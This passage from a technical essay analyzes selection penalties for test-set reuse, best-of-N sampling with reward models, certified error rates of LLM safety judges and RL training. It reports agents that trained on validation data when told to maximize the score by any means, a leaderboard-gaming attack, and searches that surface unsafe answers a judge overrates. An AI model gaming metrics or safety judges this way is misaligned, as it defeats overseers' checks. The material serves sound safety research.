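Ordinary research has rarely come close to these worst cases. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data in over a hundred machine-learning competitions run by the company Kaggle. They found little substantial overfitting, in which scores improve on reused test data but not on new data. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data leads to overfitting. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled images that researchers had reused for years. They report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new test sets, and that each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

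Accuracy on the new images was nevertheless lower, by 11–14% for ImageNet and 3–15% for CIFAR-10. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of this drop to a change in the images, not to reuse of the test set. A penalty based on the number of models tried would not have accounted for that part, because it assumes that the test questions and the eventual uses come from the same source.

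Larger test sets explain part of the difference from the prompt loops. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that machine-learning test sets typically contain at least ten thousand items. With that many, the penalty for 95 trillion histories is 4.3 points instead of 107. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that researchers' models also tend to make the same predictions, which makes their search effectively narrower. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect using the Ladder.

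Newer experiments mostly support the reassuring view. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose their training settings on the test set, trying 30 combinations per search. This inflated the scores measurably, but in 20 of 24 comparisons the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, about half of the searches showed no inflation, nearly always because a separate validation set would have selected the same settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise finds no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of the tuning runs it analyzes.

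Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report similar results for AI agents that do the research themselves in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They let agents based on Claude develop models for eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds per task. They then compressed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave it to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. If so short a description is enough, the search has in effect chosen from far fewer options than its long history suggests. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, that feedback allows about 14 million histories at the last improvement. With 5,000 validation items, the error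 is then below 4.7 points with 95% confidence. The actual gaps on the five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

This depended on how the agents searched. When Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, validation scores beat held-out results by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Many of the agents had trained on the validation data.

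Leaderboards that report several criteria are also easier to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the test set needs to grow only with log k if the number of criteria is small and fixed. If the number of criteria itself grows like log k, the test set must grow with √k, because many more submissions can then count as the best under some weighting of the criteria. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with submissions that sent each question to one of two models at random, and then combined the submissions by majority vote. The attacker falsely ranked first in 95% of trials on average when the leaderboard showed separate results for each task, compared with 49% when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. It is still unknown how often this weakness affects ordinary model development.

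## Best-of-N sampling with a learned reward model

In best-of-N sampling, a language model called the reference policy writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The search breadth is N because the answers are independent draws and no score influences what the reference policy writes next.

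The error bars are harder to obtain here than in the prompt loops, where more test questions made each score more accurate. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce its error. The only randomness is in which answers the reference policy writes. The errors of the N answers are therefore independent draws from one distribution, and the penalty depends on how often that distribution produces a large error.

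### How the tail of the errors sets the penalty

The derivation of the logarithmic rule also works for other tails. The table gives the resulting penalties for a failure probability d of 1%, in units of the scale s.

| Errors | Chance that one exceeds t | Penalty | N = 1 | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tail | exp(−t²/2s²) | s · √(2 ln(N/d)) | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Exponential tail | exp(−t/s) | s · ln(N/d) | 4.6 | 11.5 | 18.4 |
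| Power law with exponent 3 | (s/t)³ | s · (N/d)^(1/3) | 4.6 | 46 | 464 |
| Any errors with root-mean-square s | at most (s/t)² | s · √(N/d) | 10 | 316 | 10,000 |

Sampling a million answers instead of one doubles the penalty for normal errors, quadruples it for exponential errors, and multiplies it by 100 for power-law errors. The exponential and power-law penalties are almost the same at N = 1, so small searches give little indication of how much the penalty will grow, as with the heavy-tailed errors of Dearnaley's agent.

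*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers the family of rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). The bound on what best-of-N can reach then grows like (log N)^(1/θ). This is √(log N) for normal tails (θ = 2), log N for exponential tails (θ = 1), and (log N)², which is still slow, for θ = 1/2. Power laws are outside this family because their tails fall more slowly than any of these.

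The last row of the table holds for every distribution, whatever the shape of its tail, and uses only the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). It is also the row closest to what designers usually know, since they can estimate an average error from a modest sample of answers.

### When only the average error is known

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes best-of-N sampling assuming that, for a given prompt, the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on answers drawn from the reference policy. Rare answers contribute little to this average, even if the reward model badly overrates them.

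Suppose true values and scores both run from 0 to 1. One answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a score of 1, higher than any other answer, and the reward model scores the rest correctly. The root-mean-square error is √(1/10,000), or 0.01. Best-of-N returns the worthless answer whenever it is among the N samples, so the average overestimate equals the probability that this happens.

| N | Average overestimate | Normal-error rule, 0.01 · √(2 ln N) | Limit for any errors, 0.01 · √N |
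|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 3.16 |

At N = 10,000, a designer who assumes the errors are normally distributed reserves about 0.04 for an overestimate that averages 0.63. The same rule reserves more than enough at N = 100, so a test at that size would not reveal the shortfall. Checking answers by hand would probably not help either, because someone who checked 1,000 random answers would have a 90% chance of never seeing a worthless one.

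The logarithmic formula still holds in this example if s is a valid width. The errors have a limited range, so they are sub-Gaussian, but the smallest valid width is about 0.23, not 0.01. Multiplying 0.23 by √(2 ln 10,000) gives a penalty of about 1, which is the whole scale. The 0.01 came from using the root-mean-square error as the width, which is correct for normal errors but can be far too small for others.

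The limit in the last column holds because Best-of-N can return only answers that the reference policy writes, so it returns any given answer at most N times as often as a single draw would. The average squared error of the returned answer is therefore at most N · ε², and its average error is at most √N · ε. In the example, the average overestimate is about 0.63 times this limit when N is 10,000. The ratio is about the same for other values of N if the worthless answer is made to appear once in N draws.

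An overrated answer may still be good, so an overestimate does not always cause a loss. Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues bounds the loss, which is how far the true value of the returned answer falls below that of an answer from some better policy, called the comparator. The bound depends on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy writes the kinds of answer that the comparator would give. The coverage coefficient C measures this by dividing each answer's probability under the comparator by its probability under the reference policy, then averaging this ratio over the comparator's answers. A small C means good coverage. If the reference policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the comparator gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but no wrong ones, C is 20.

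Let R be the top of the scale. Once N is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε), the loss from best-of-N is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term, which bounds the overestimate, grows with N. When N balances the two terms, the loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the effects of R and C.

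Theorem 3.2 shows that for each error level ε up to 1/4 and each N above a small constant, there is a problem with good coverage where best-of-N loses at least about √N · ε, up to logarithmic factors. The loss is therefore not just a result of loose analysis. The theorem also shows that no choice of N can guarantee a loss much below ε^(2/3). Other selection methods can do better, but Huang and colleagues prove that none can guarantee a loss below √C · ε / 4. With ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, so the gap between best-of-N and the best possible method can be substantial.

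These worst cases do not show that real reward models make such errors. If the errors have normal tails, the penalty still grows only with √(log N). But a low average error is not evidence that the tails are normal, so a designer who has measured only the average error cannot rule out growth with √N.

### Limiting how far selection can move

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which chooses an answer at random, favoring high scores, instead of returning the top-scoring one. It also applies a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a coefficient β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. This divergence is half the average of (r − 1)² over the reference policy's answers, where r is an answer's new probability divided by its probability under the reference policy.

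The distribution with the best average score after this penalty has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by the weight

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. Answers that score below the cutoff have no chance of selection. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score.

The algorithm uses rejection sampling to sample from this distribution, without further training of either model. It draws N answers, scores them and calculates the cutoff. It then goes through the answers one at a time and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest weight any answer could have. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one more draw from the reference policy if it accepts none of the N.

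In the earlier example, suppose 10% of answers are good, with a true value of 0.9, one in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the rest are mediocre, with a true value of 0.5. With β = 0.02, the cutoff is about 0.7, so good answers get a weight of 10, mediocre answers 0, and worthless answers 15. The algorithm therefore returns a worthless answer about 0.15% of the time, however large N is. Best-of-N returns one 63% of the time at N = 10,000 and almost always at N = 100,000.

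Theorem 4.1 turns this into a general guarantee. Once N exceeds about R/β, times a logarithmic factor, the loss is at most a constant times

√C · ε + β · C + ε² / β

N does not appear in this expression. A fixed penalty can therefore guarantee a minimum level of performance for any N, provided it limits how far selection moves from the reference policy. The best coefficient is about ε/√C, which reduces the expression to a constant times √C · ε. No method can guarantee a value smaller by more than a constant factor. Penalizing KL divergence, a more common measure of distance from the reference policy, gives weights that grow exponentially with the score, and no choice of coefficient achieves the same guarantee in general.

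This reply changes the question of how fast a penalty must grow, because the effective breadth of the search stops growing when no answer can become more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the example, the algorithm accepts an answer after about 15 draws on average, so drawing a million answers instead of a thousand does little except make the cutoff more accurate. The system is safe at large N because it makes almost no use of the extra search.

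The floor also depends on the coefficient. In the same example, β = 0.1 makes the algorithm return a mediocre answer 54% of the time. With β = 0.00001, only the worthless answer scores above the cutoff, so with enough draws the algorithm always returns it. The right value lies between these two, but calculating it requires C and ε, and a designer seldom knows either for a particular prompt. Poor coverage can make the guarantee vacuous even with the right coefficient. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a million attempts and ε is 0.01, then √C · ε is 10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

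Huang and colleagues note that the algorithm's performance may at first exceed the guaranteed level and then decline as N grows, though it cannot fall below that level.

### When the extra caution pays

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and compared the methods at N = 8,192. The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, with two reward models, the small OASST and the larger ARMO-RM. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the reference policy.

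| Task | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| MATH | ARMO-RM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With OASST, searching through 8,192 answers was worse than not searching, and the penalty turned the loss into a small gain. With ARMO-RM, plain best-of-N clearly beat InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, even though Huang and colleagues used the best coefficient for InferenceTimePessimism and did not tune N. On one GSM8K question they examined, ARMO-RM scored the best-scoring wrong answer below the best-scoring correct one. A wider search can only help on such a question, and the penalty hinders it.

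The theory also predicts that well-tuned best-of-N will do nearly as well on tasks like these, where an answer is either right or wrong. The gap between the two methods can be large only if the comparator favors some answers much more strongly than others, relative to the reference policy. Proofs graded with partial credit might meet this condition, but the experiments did not include any.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) makes a broader case for best-of-N by measuring success with the win rate, which is how often the returned answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference policy. It measures the reward model's error by how often the model puts two random answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It still deteriorates if N is too large,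 because the error term in the paper's bound grows in proportion to N.

Their remedy is simpler than rejection sampling. The system ranks the N answers by score and returns one at random from the top 1/M of them, where M stays fixed as N grows. The upper bound on the loss then contains M times the ordering error, a term for answers that the reference policy writes too rarely, and 1/N, so the bound does not get worse with a wider search. With M = 10 in the earlier example, the system returns the worthless answer about 0.1% of the time. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method can do much worse than this one on win rate.

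The win rate suits chat assistants, where developers have only comparisons between answers. It is less suitable for judging safety, because a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one each count as one defeat. Sriraman and Block show that a small ordering error does not imply a small loss in average true value.

A third approach varies the caution from prompt to prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the upper tail from the top √N scores and use it to move between an aggressive rule and InferenceTimePessimism. They call a tail heavy when many answers score near the top of a fixed scale, which is different from the power-law errors in the table above, and they argue that prompts with heavy tails need more caution. In tests with up to 1,024 answers, InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline of best-of-N but stopped improving early, and their method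 reached higher true values. The shape of the tail varied widely across 500 prompts, so a single coefficient would be too cautious for some and not cautious enough for others. But the tail of the scores is only indirect evidence about the errors, since an easy question can also have many answers near the top of the scale.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the chi-squared penalty treats rare answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They return to subtracting a separate penalty from each answer's score. To estimate how unfamiliar an answer is, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using answers that the reference policy wrote to GSM8K training questions. The network predicts well on similar answers and poorly on unusual ones, so its prediction error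 serves as the penalty. They call the method caution because other researchers use the same kind of error as a bonus to make a learning system curious.

Their theorem concerns a simplified model in which each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Some of the numbers describe familiar features and the others unfamiliar ones. The true value is a weighted sum of the familiar features. The reward model gets that part right but adds a weighted sum of the unfamiliar features, which is pure error. If the true values have standard deviation a and the errors have standard deviation b, the answer that best-of-N returns has an average true value of

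a² / √(a² + b²) · m

where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, close to √(2 ln N) for large N. The best of the N answers averages a · m. When a and b are equal, best-of-N therefore achieves 71% of the possible value, and the shortfall grows like √(log N).

The caution penalty is a fixed weight times the overall size of an answer's unfamiliar features. If the weight is large enough, the penalty exceeds the error on every possible answer, because a larger error requires larger unfamiliar features. The shortfall from the best answer then stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N, and the advantage over best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N). The union bound requires a larger penalty for larger N only because each error bar has a small chance of being too short. Here that chance is zero, so the weight doesn't need to grow with N.

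Real systems may not satisfy the assumptions behind this result. The reward model must be exactly right about familiar features, and the network's training examples must contain no unfamiliar ones. In the experiments, those examples came from the reference policy, which in the theorem produces both familiar and unfamiliar features. The theoretical model also doesn't reproduce the problem that motivated it, because in its formula the true value of best-of-N always rises with N, whereas in practice accuracy often falls.

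The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the reference policy, OASST as the reward model, and up to 512 answers per question. Besides GSM8K, Yu and colleagues tested two harder question sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, without retraining the network. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
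|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy and removed most of the decline. It also helped on the other two sets, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell 7.5 points from its peak with the penalty, compared with less than one point when the system chose the most familiar answer. The reward model's scores were evidently so misleading there that using them at all made the results worse.

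Yu and colleagues rescaled scores and penalties to the same spread and used the same penalty weight for every N. Their list of settings gives this weight as 0.8, although their text mentions 0.2. The results fit 0.8. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% without the penalty, 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8. The success of a fixed weight is consistent with their theorem, but it is weak evidence against the logarithmic rule, because the multiplier for 99% confidence rises only from 3.0 at N = 1 to 4.7 at N = 512. A weight larger than small N requires could easily be large enough at N = 512 too.

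The penalty also isn't the kind of error bar that the rule requires. A network that predicted the reward model's features more accurately selected slightly worse answers, apparently because it had also learned to predict the features of unusual answers. The penalty partly detects formatting. GSM8K answers must end with the result in a set form. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that didn't use this form near the top of 1,000, while the combined score ranked it near the bottom. The penalty helps when bad answers look unusual, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer in a familiar style that the reward model overrates.

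## Safety judges with certified error rates

A safety judge is a language model that reads another model's output and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Developers use judges such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard to decide whether to block an answer. These judges are deep neural networks, like the reward models in best-of-N sampling, so the objection that guarantees for such networks are vacuous also applies to them.

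### Two logarithms

The penalty s · √(2 ln(N/d)) contains the logarithm of the number of options searched, but the objection concerns a different logarithm. When the evaluator is a trained network, the designer must also use labeled examples to estimate how large its errors are. If the network was trained on the same examples, the estimate is too low because training picked this network for doing well on them. A winning option's score is too high for the same reason. The correction to the error estimate contains the logarithm of the number of networks that training could have produced. The first logarithm is about 14 for a search of a million options, while the second is about 89 billion for a network with eight billion 16-bit parameters.

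The simplest correction depends on how long a description the network needs. Before seeing the examples, the designer fixes a code that gives every possible network its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. A network whose string has b bits gets a share d/2ᵇ of the failure probability d. Kraft's inequality, a theorem about such codes, guarantees that the shares add up to no more than d. For one network tested on n independent examples, the chance that its measured error rate is more than t too low is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to the network's share gives a limit that holds for all networks at once, with probability at least 1 − d:

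true error rate − measured error rate ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound in this form. It is the union bound again, with 2ᵇ in place of N, except that networks with shorter descriptions get a smaller penalty.

With 300,000 examples, the gap for the eight-billion-parameter network is about 380. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the gap to 0.1 takes about 35 labeled examples per bit, or more than four trillion for this network. But if training only makes a change that can be described in 80 bits, the gap is about 0.19 with 792 examples, at 95% confidence.

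### Why the early bounds failed

The objection rests largely on an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels of training images with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, which is a 90% error rate on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With the true labels, the same kind of network does well on new images. A guarantee that covers every network of this kind therefore has to allow for one that makes no errors in training and has a 90% error rate on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that if training chose from a simple class of networks, it would have failed to fit the random labels.

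Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first useful error bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which certifies a probability distribution over networks instead of a single one. The designer fixes a prior distribution before seeing the data, and the KL divergence between the distribution chosen after training and this prior replaces the penalty b ln 2. If the chosen distribution is a single network, the penalty is the negative logarithm of its prior probability, so a b-bit description corresponds to a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ. Dziugaite and Roy found that many networks close to the trained one also had low error. A broad distribution over these neighbors has a much smaller penalty than exact weights.

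On a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the bounds on the error rate were 16–22%, well above the rate of around 3% measured on held-out data. The bounds applied to a network that redraws its weights at random for every prediction.

Other researchers tried to certify the trained network itself, usually with bounds that grow with the size of its weights or their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these bounds got worse with more data. In their main MNIST experiment, ten times as many training examples cut the test error by about 63% but made the bounds almost five times as large, because the weights moved farther during training. The problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

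Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed cases where a whole family of bounds must fail. These bounds limit the gap between measured and true error for every network that training might return. In the constructed cases, all of those networks have a tiny true error, but one of them can get nearly every example in a given data set wrong, so the limit has to be close to 1. This cannot happen when the number of possible networks is small enough, because the union bound still works. A designer who wants a guarantee from the training data can therefore try to keep that number small by making the trained part of the network very simple.

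### Adapting a judge with 80 bits

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for five existing judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They adapt each judge to four sets of labeled examples with different definitions of unsafe content. The original judge stays fixed, so the bound counts only the bits needed to describe the adaptor, which is the change that training makes to the judge. This requires that the original judge's developers did not use the certification examples, and Lamb and colleagues know of no such use.

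LoRA, the most common kind of adaptor, adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the judge's weight matrices. On BeaverTails, the largest of the four sets, a compressed LoRA adaptor takes 0.8 to 28 million bits. Even with 300,567 examples, the simple bound gives a gap of 0.96 to 5.7. Lamb and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound, but it was also vacuous for LoRA in every case.

Lamb and colleagues' own adaptor, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number per layer, and fixed matrices determine how that number changes all the weights in the layer. For the largest Llama Guard judge, which has 32 layers, they round each number to −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. This takes 64 bits for the numbers and 16 for the scale. A version with a separate scale for each layer takes 576 bits. The full description also includes a few items such as the random seed and the choice of settings. Choosing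 the best of a thousand settings adds only ten bits.

The table shows the range across the five judges. A certificate is an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Examples | LoRA, test error | LoRA, certificate | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-GT, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 100% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 100% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
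| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 100% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 100% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The BeaverTails certificates, 0.169 to 0.226, are within about two percentage points of the test error. The compression raises the judges' error rate on BeaverTails by 2.1 to 6.7 points with LoRA-GT compared with LoRA. The length of the adaptor's description affected the certificate more than the size of the judge did.

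### Shorter descriptions

An 80-bit adaptor can work because the original judge already has most of the ability it needs. For a model trained from scratch, the description has to cover everything the model learned. Storing rounded weights takes more bits for a larger model, so larger models get worse bounds even when they predict better.

Qiu and colleagues avoid this by describing the training instead of the weights. A student model proposes random training texts, and a teacher model that has learned from real data selects one of them for the student to train on. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the proposals, so the description only has to record which one the teacher selected. This takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when they already agree. They trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, and needed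 around one bit per parameter for the description. This number fell as the models grew, so the bounds improved with size. For billion-parameter models, they were better than the bounds for an ideal 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy. The guarantee covers the student's average loss in predicting the next token, not the teacher's.

Similar bounds also exist for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers during training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with a large adaptor, then trained a tiny adaptor to imitate the resulting model and rounded the tiny adaptor's numbers to five levels. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the tiny adaptor, so the first stage can explore freely. Across experiments in mathematics,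 programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the tiny adaptor's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Standard LoRA adaptors for the same model again gave vacuous bounds.

A designer who changes only the judge's instruction can base the penalty in the error bound on the probability that a language model assigns to that instruction. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) tests this on hate speech detection. Given a short description of the task, the instruction "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits to encode. The bound on its error rate was 47%, and its test error was 11%. A longer instruction optimized only for accuracy took about 120 bits. It made fewer errors on the training comments (8.7% compared with 13.1%) but more on the test comments, and its bound was vacuous. In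 this small experiment, the penalty favored the instruction that worked better on new comments.

Descriptions of weights can also include differences that have no effect. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, therefore treat all versions of a model with the same loss on every input as one. If two of three equally likely versions behave identically, the description of either becomes one bit shorter. They obtained useful bounds for complete language models this way.

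### Setting examples aside

A much simpler way to get a useful bound for a deep network is to test it on labeled examples never used for training. The network's description length then drops out of the formula, and the gap is only √(ln(1/d)/2n). BeaverTails has 33,396 test examples. Lamb and colleagues report the best of six LoRA settings on the test data, which raises the logarithm to ln(6/d), but at 95% confidence the gap is still only 0.8 points. The standard LoRA judges therefore get certificates of about 15%, lower than the best LoRA-GT certificate, and they are also more accurate. With only the 196 test examples in Egida, the LoRA judges would still get certificates of about 20–22%, compared with 36–39.5% for LoRA-GT.

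Held-out tests do less well when very few examples are set aside. In tests by Lamb and colleagues, the compression bound was then up to 27 points better on Egida. Held-out bounds became better once about 10% of the examples were set aside on the two small datasets and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within three points of each other. Lamb and colleagues also value their bound because it shows how simplicity is related to generalization, which a held-out test does not. But a designer who only wants a valid error rate can use a held-out test, an option that was available long before anyone found a useful PAC-Bayes bound. The main weakness of held-out tests, which prompt optimizers exposed, is that the designer can't keep choosing new judges on the same examples without a further correction.

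*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) appears to provide a useful bound without compression or held-out data. It reports bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters, including a 30% error bound for a network with 20% validation error. But the computable formula depends on the network only through its training error. The other terms depend on how the examples are spread over regions of the input space. A network that had memorized random labels would get a similar certificate despite being wrong about nearly every new image, so the theorem cannot be correct in general for examples the network trained on. For other examples, the ordinary held-out bound is simpler.

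### The best-scoring output of a search

Held-out and compression certificates both limit a judge's average error on answers like those in the sample. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the generator's weights, its method of choosing words, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts stay the same between certification and use. The sample may contain difficult cases, and Egida consists of attempts to trick models into giving unsafe answers. But its answers come from ten models, and the certificate applies only to that mixture. If each model wrote a tenth of the answers, misclassifying every answer from one model would raise a judge's average error by at most ten percentage points.

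A search against the judge changes the generator in this sense. If a system draws N answers and returns the one that the judge rates most likely to be safe, it is choosing its output in a new way, and answers that the judge overrates are more common among the selected answers than among single draws. The same problem arises if a user rewords a request until the judge accepts the answer, which changes the distribution of prompts, or if a developer trains the generator to satisfy the judge, which changes the generator's weights.

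Suppose two judges each have an error rate of 1%, far lower than any in the table, and all their errors are unsafe answers that they classify as safe. The first judge gives these answers a 51% probability of being safe and gives safe answers at least 90%. With this judge, the system returns an unsafe answer only if none of the N answers it draws is safe. The second judge gives the same unsafe answers 99.9%, more than it gives any other answer. With this judge, the system returns an unsafe answer whenever it draws one of them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or 63% for 100 draws and over 99.99% for 1,000.

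Both judges have the same certificate for average error rate. When a designer knows only the average error, this kind of worst case makes the loss from best-of-N sampling grow with √N. With the best certificate in the earlier table, 16.9%, the worst-case chance of returning a misclassified answer exceeds 50% at four draws.

Average error is also a poor measure of safety when unsafe answers are rare. If 1% of a generator's answers are unsafe, a judge that classifies everything as safe has an error rate of 1%. Independent draws are a milder form of search than one guided by the judge's scores. Than and Phan find that the errors of image classifiers concentrate in particular regions of the input space, and a guided search could lead directly to such a region.

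A designer could try to rule out the second judge before running the search. Keeping the risk below 1% at N = 1,000 requires overconfident errors to occur less than about once in 100,000 answers. Establishing this with 95% confidence, without assumptions about the tail of the errors, takes about 300,000 labeled answers from the generator with no such error among them. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to N, not its logarithm.

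Certifying the whole search as if it were a single generator takes far fewer labels. The designer runs the search on fresh prompts where a bad answer can do no harm, and people label the winners. If they find no unsafe answers among 300 winners, the true rate of unsafe winners is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever N is. This works if people can recognize an unsafe winner, but the result applies only to the search the designer tested. A certificate at N = 100 does not cover N = 100,000, or a generator that has since been trained against the judge.

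Bounds for deep networks are therefore not always vacuous. Many bounds that use only the training data are, including those for standard LoRA adaptors, but designers can avoid these by compressing the adaptor or setting examples aside. The more serious problem for the logarithmic rule is that these methods certify average error, while the rule needs error bars that hold for whichever output a stronger search selects.

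## A language model trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Once trained, the language model writes a single answer to each request without comparing options. The reward model may still badly overrate that answer, because training has already moved the language model toward whatever scores well. The logarithmic rule needs a search breadth N, and critics object that such a model has no obvious N.

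### Five candidates for N

Suppose a developer trains a reference policy on a million scored answers. The trained model then writes one plan of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. On the reference policy's answers, the reward model's errors average zero and are sub-Gaussian with width s. The table shows the cap √(2 ln N) for five ways of counting. The 20 nats and 8 nats are made-up values.

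| What the developer counts | ln N, or nats | Cap on average error, in widths |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written at deployment (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information between the errors and the choice | 8 | 4.0 |
| Answers scored during training (1 million) | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 20 | 6.3 |
| All possible texts (10⁵⁰⁰⁰) | 11,513 | 152 |

Counting answers at deployment ignores selection during training. Counting all possible texts is valid if s covers the error on every text, but the cap grows with the square root of the length, reaching 303 widths at 4,000 tokens. Such a cap is usually too loose to be useful, like the earlier one for hundred-word texts. Most of those texts are gibberish that the model would never write. A search with many options can still be narrow, as when the infinitely many masses in a particle search amounted to about six independent regions.

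The number of answers scored during training can be far too low a count of the options, though it seems a natural compromise. For example, an answer might consist of 1,000 choices between two equally good words, with the reference policy making each choice at random. For each choice, the reward model overrates one word by a point and underrates the other by a point. The error in a whole answer then has a width of √1,000, or about 32 points. Every score is a sum of the same 1,000 unknown quantities, so about 1,000 scored answers are enough to work out which words the reward model overrates. If a model always picks those words, its answers are overrated by 1,000 points, or about 32 widths, while the cap for 1,000 options is 3.7 widths. The count can also be too high, because a million scored answers leave the model almost unchanged if the developer makes the training steps tiny.

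### Measuring breadth by KL divergence

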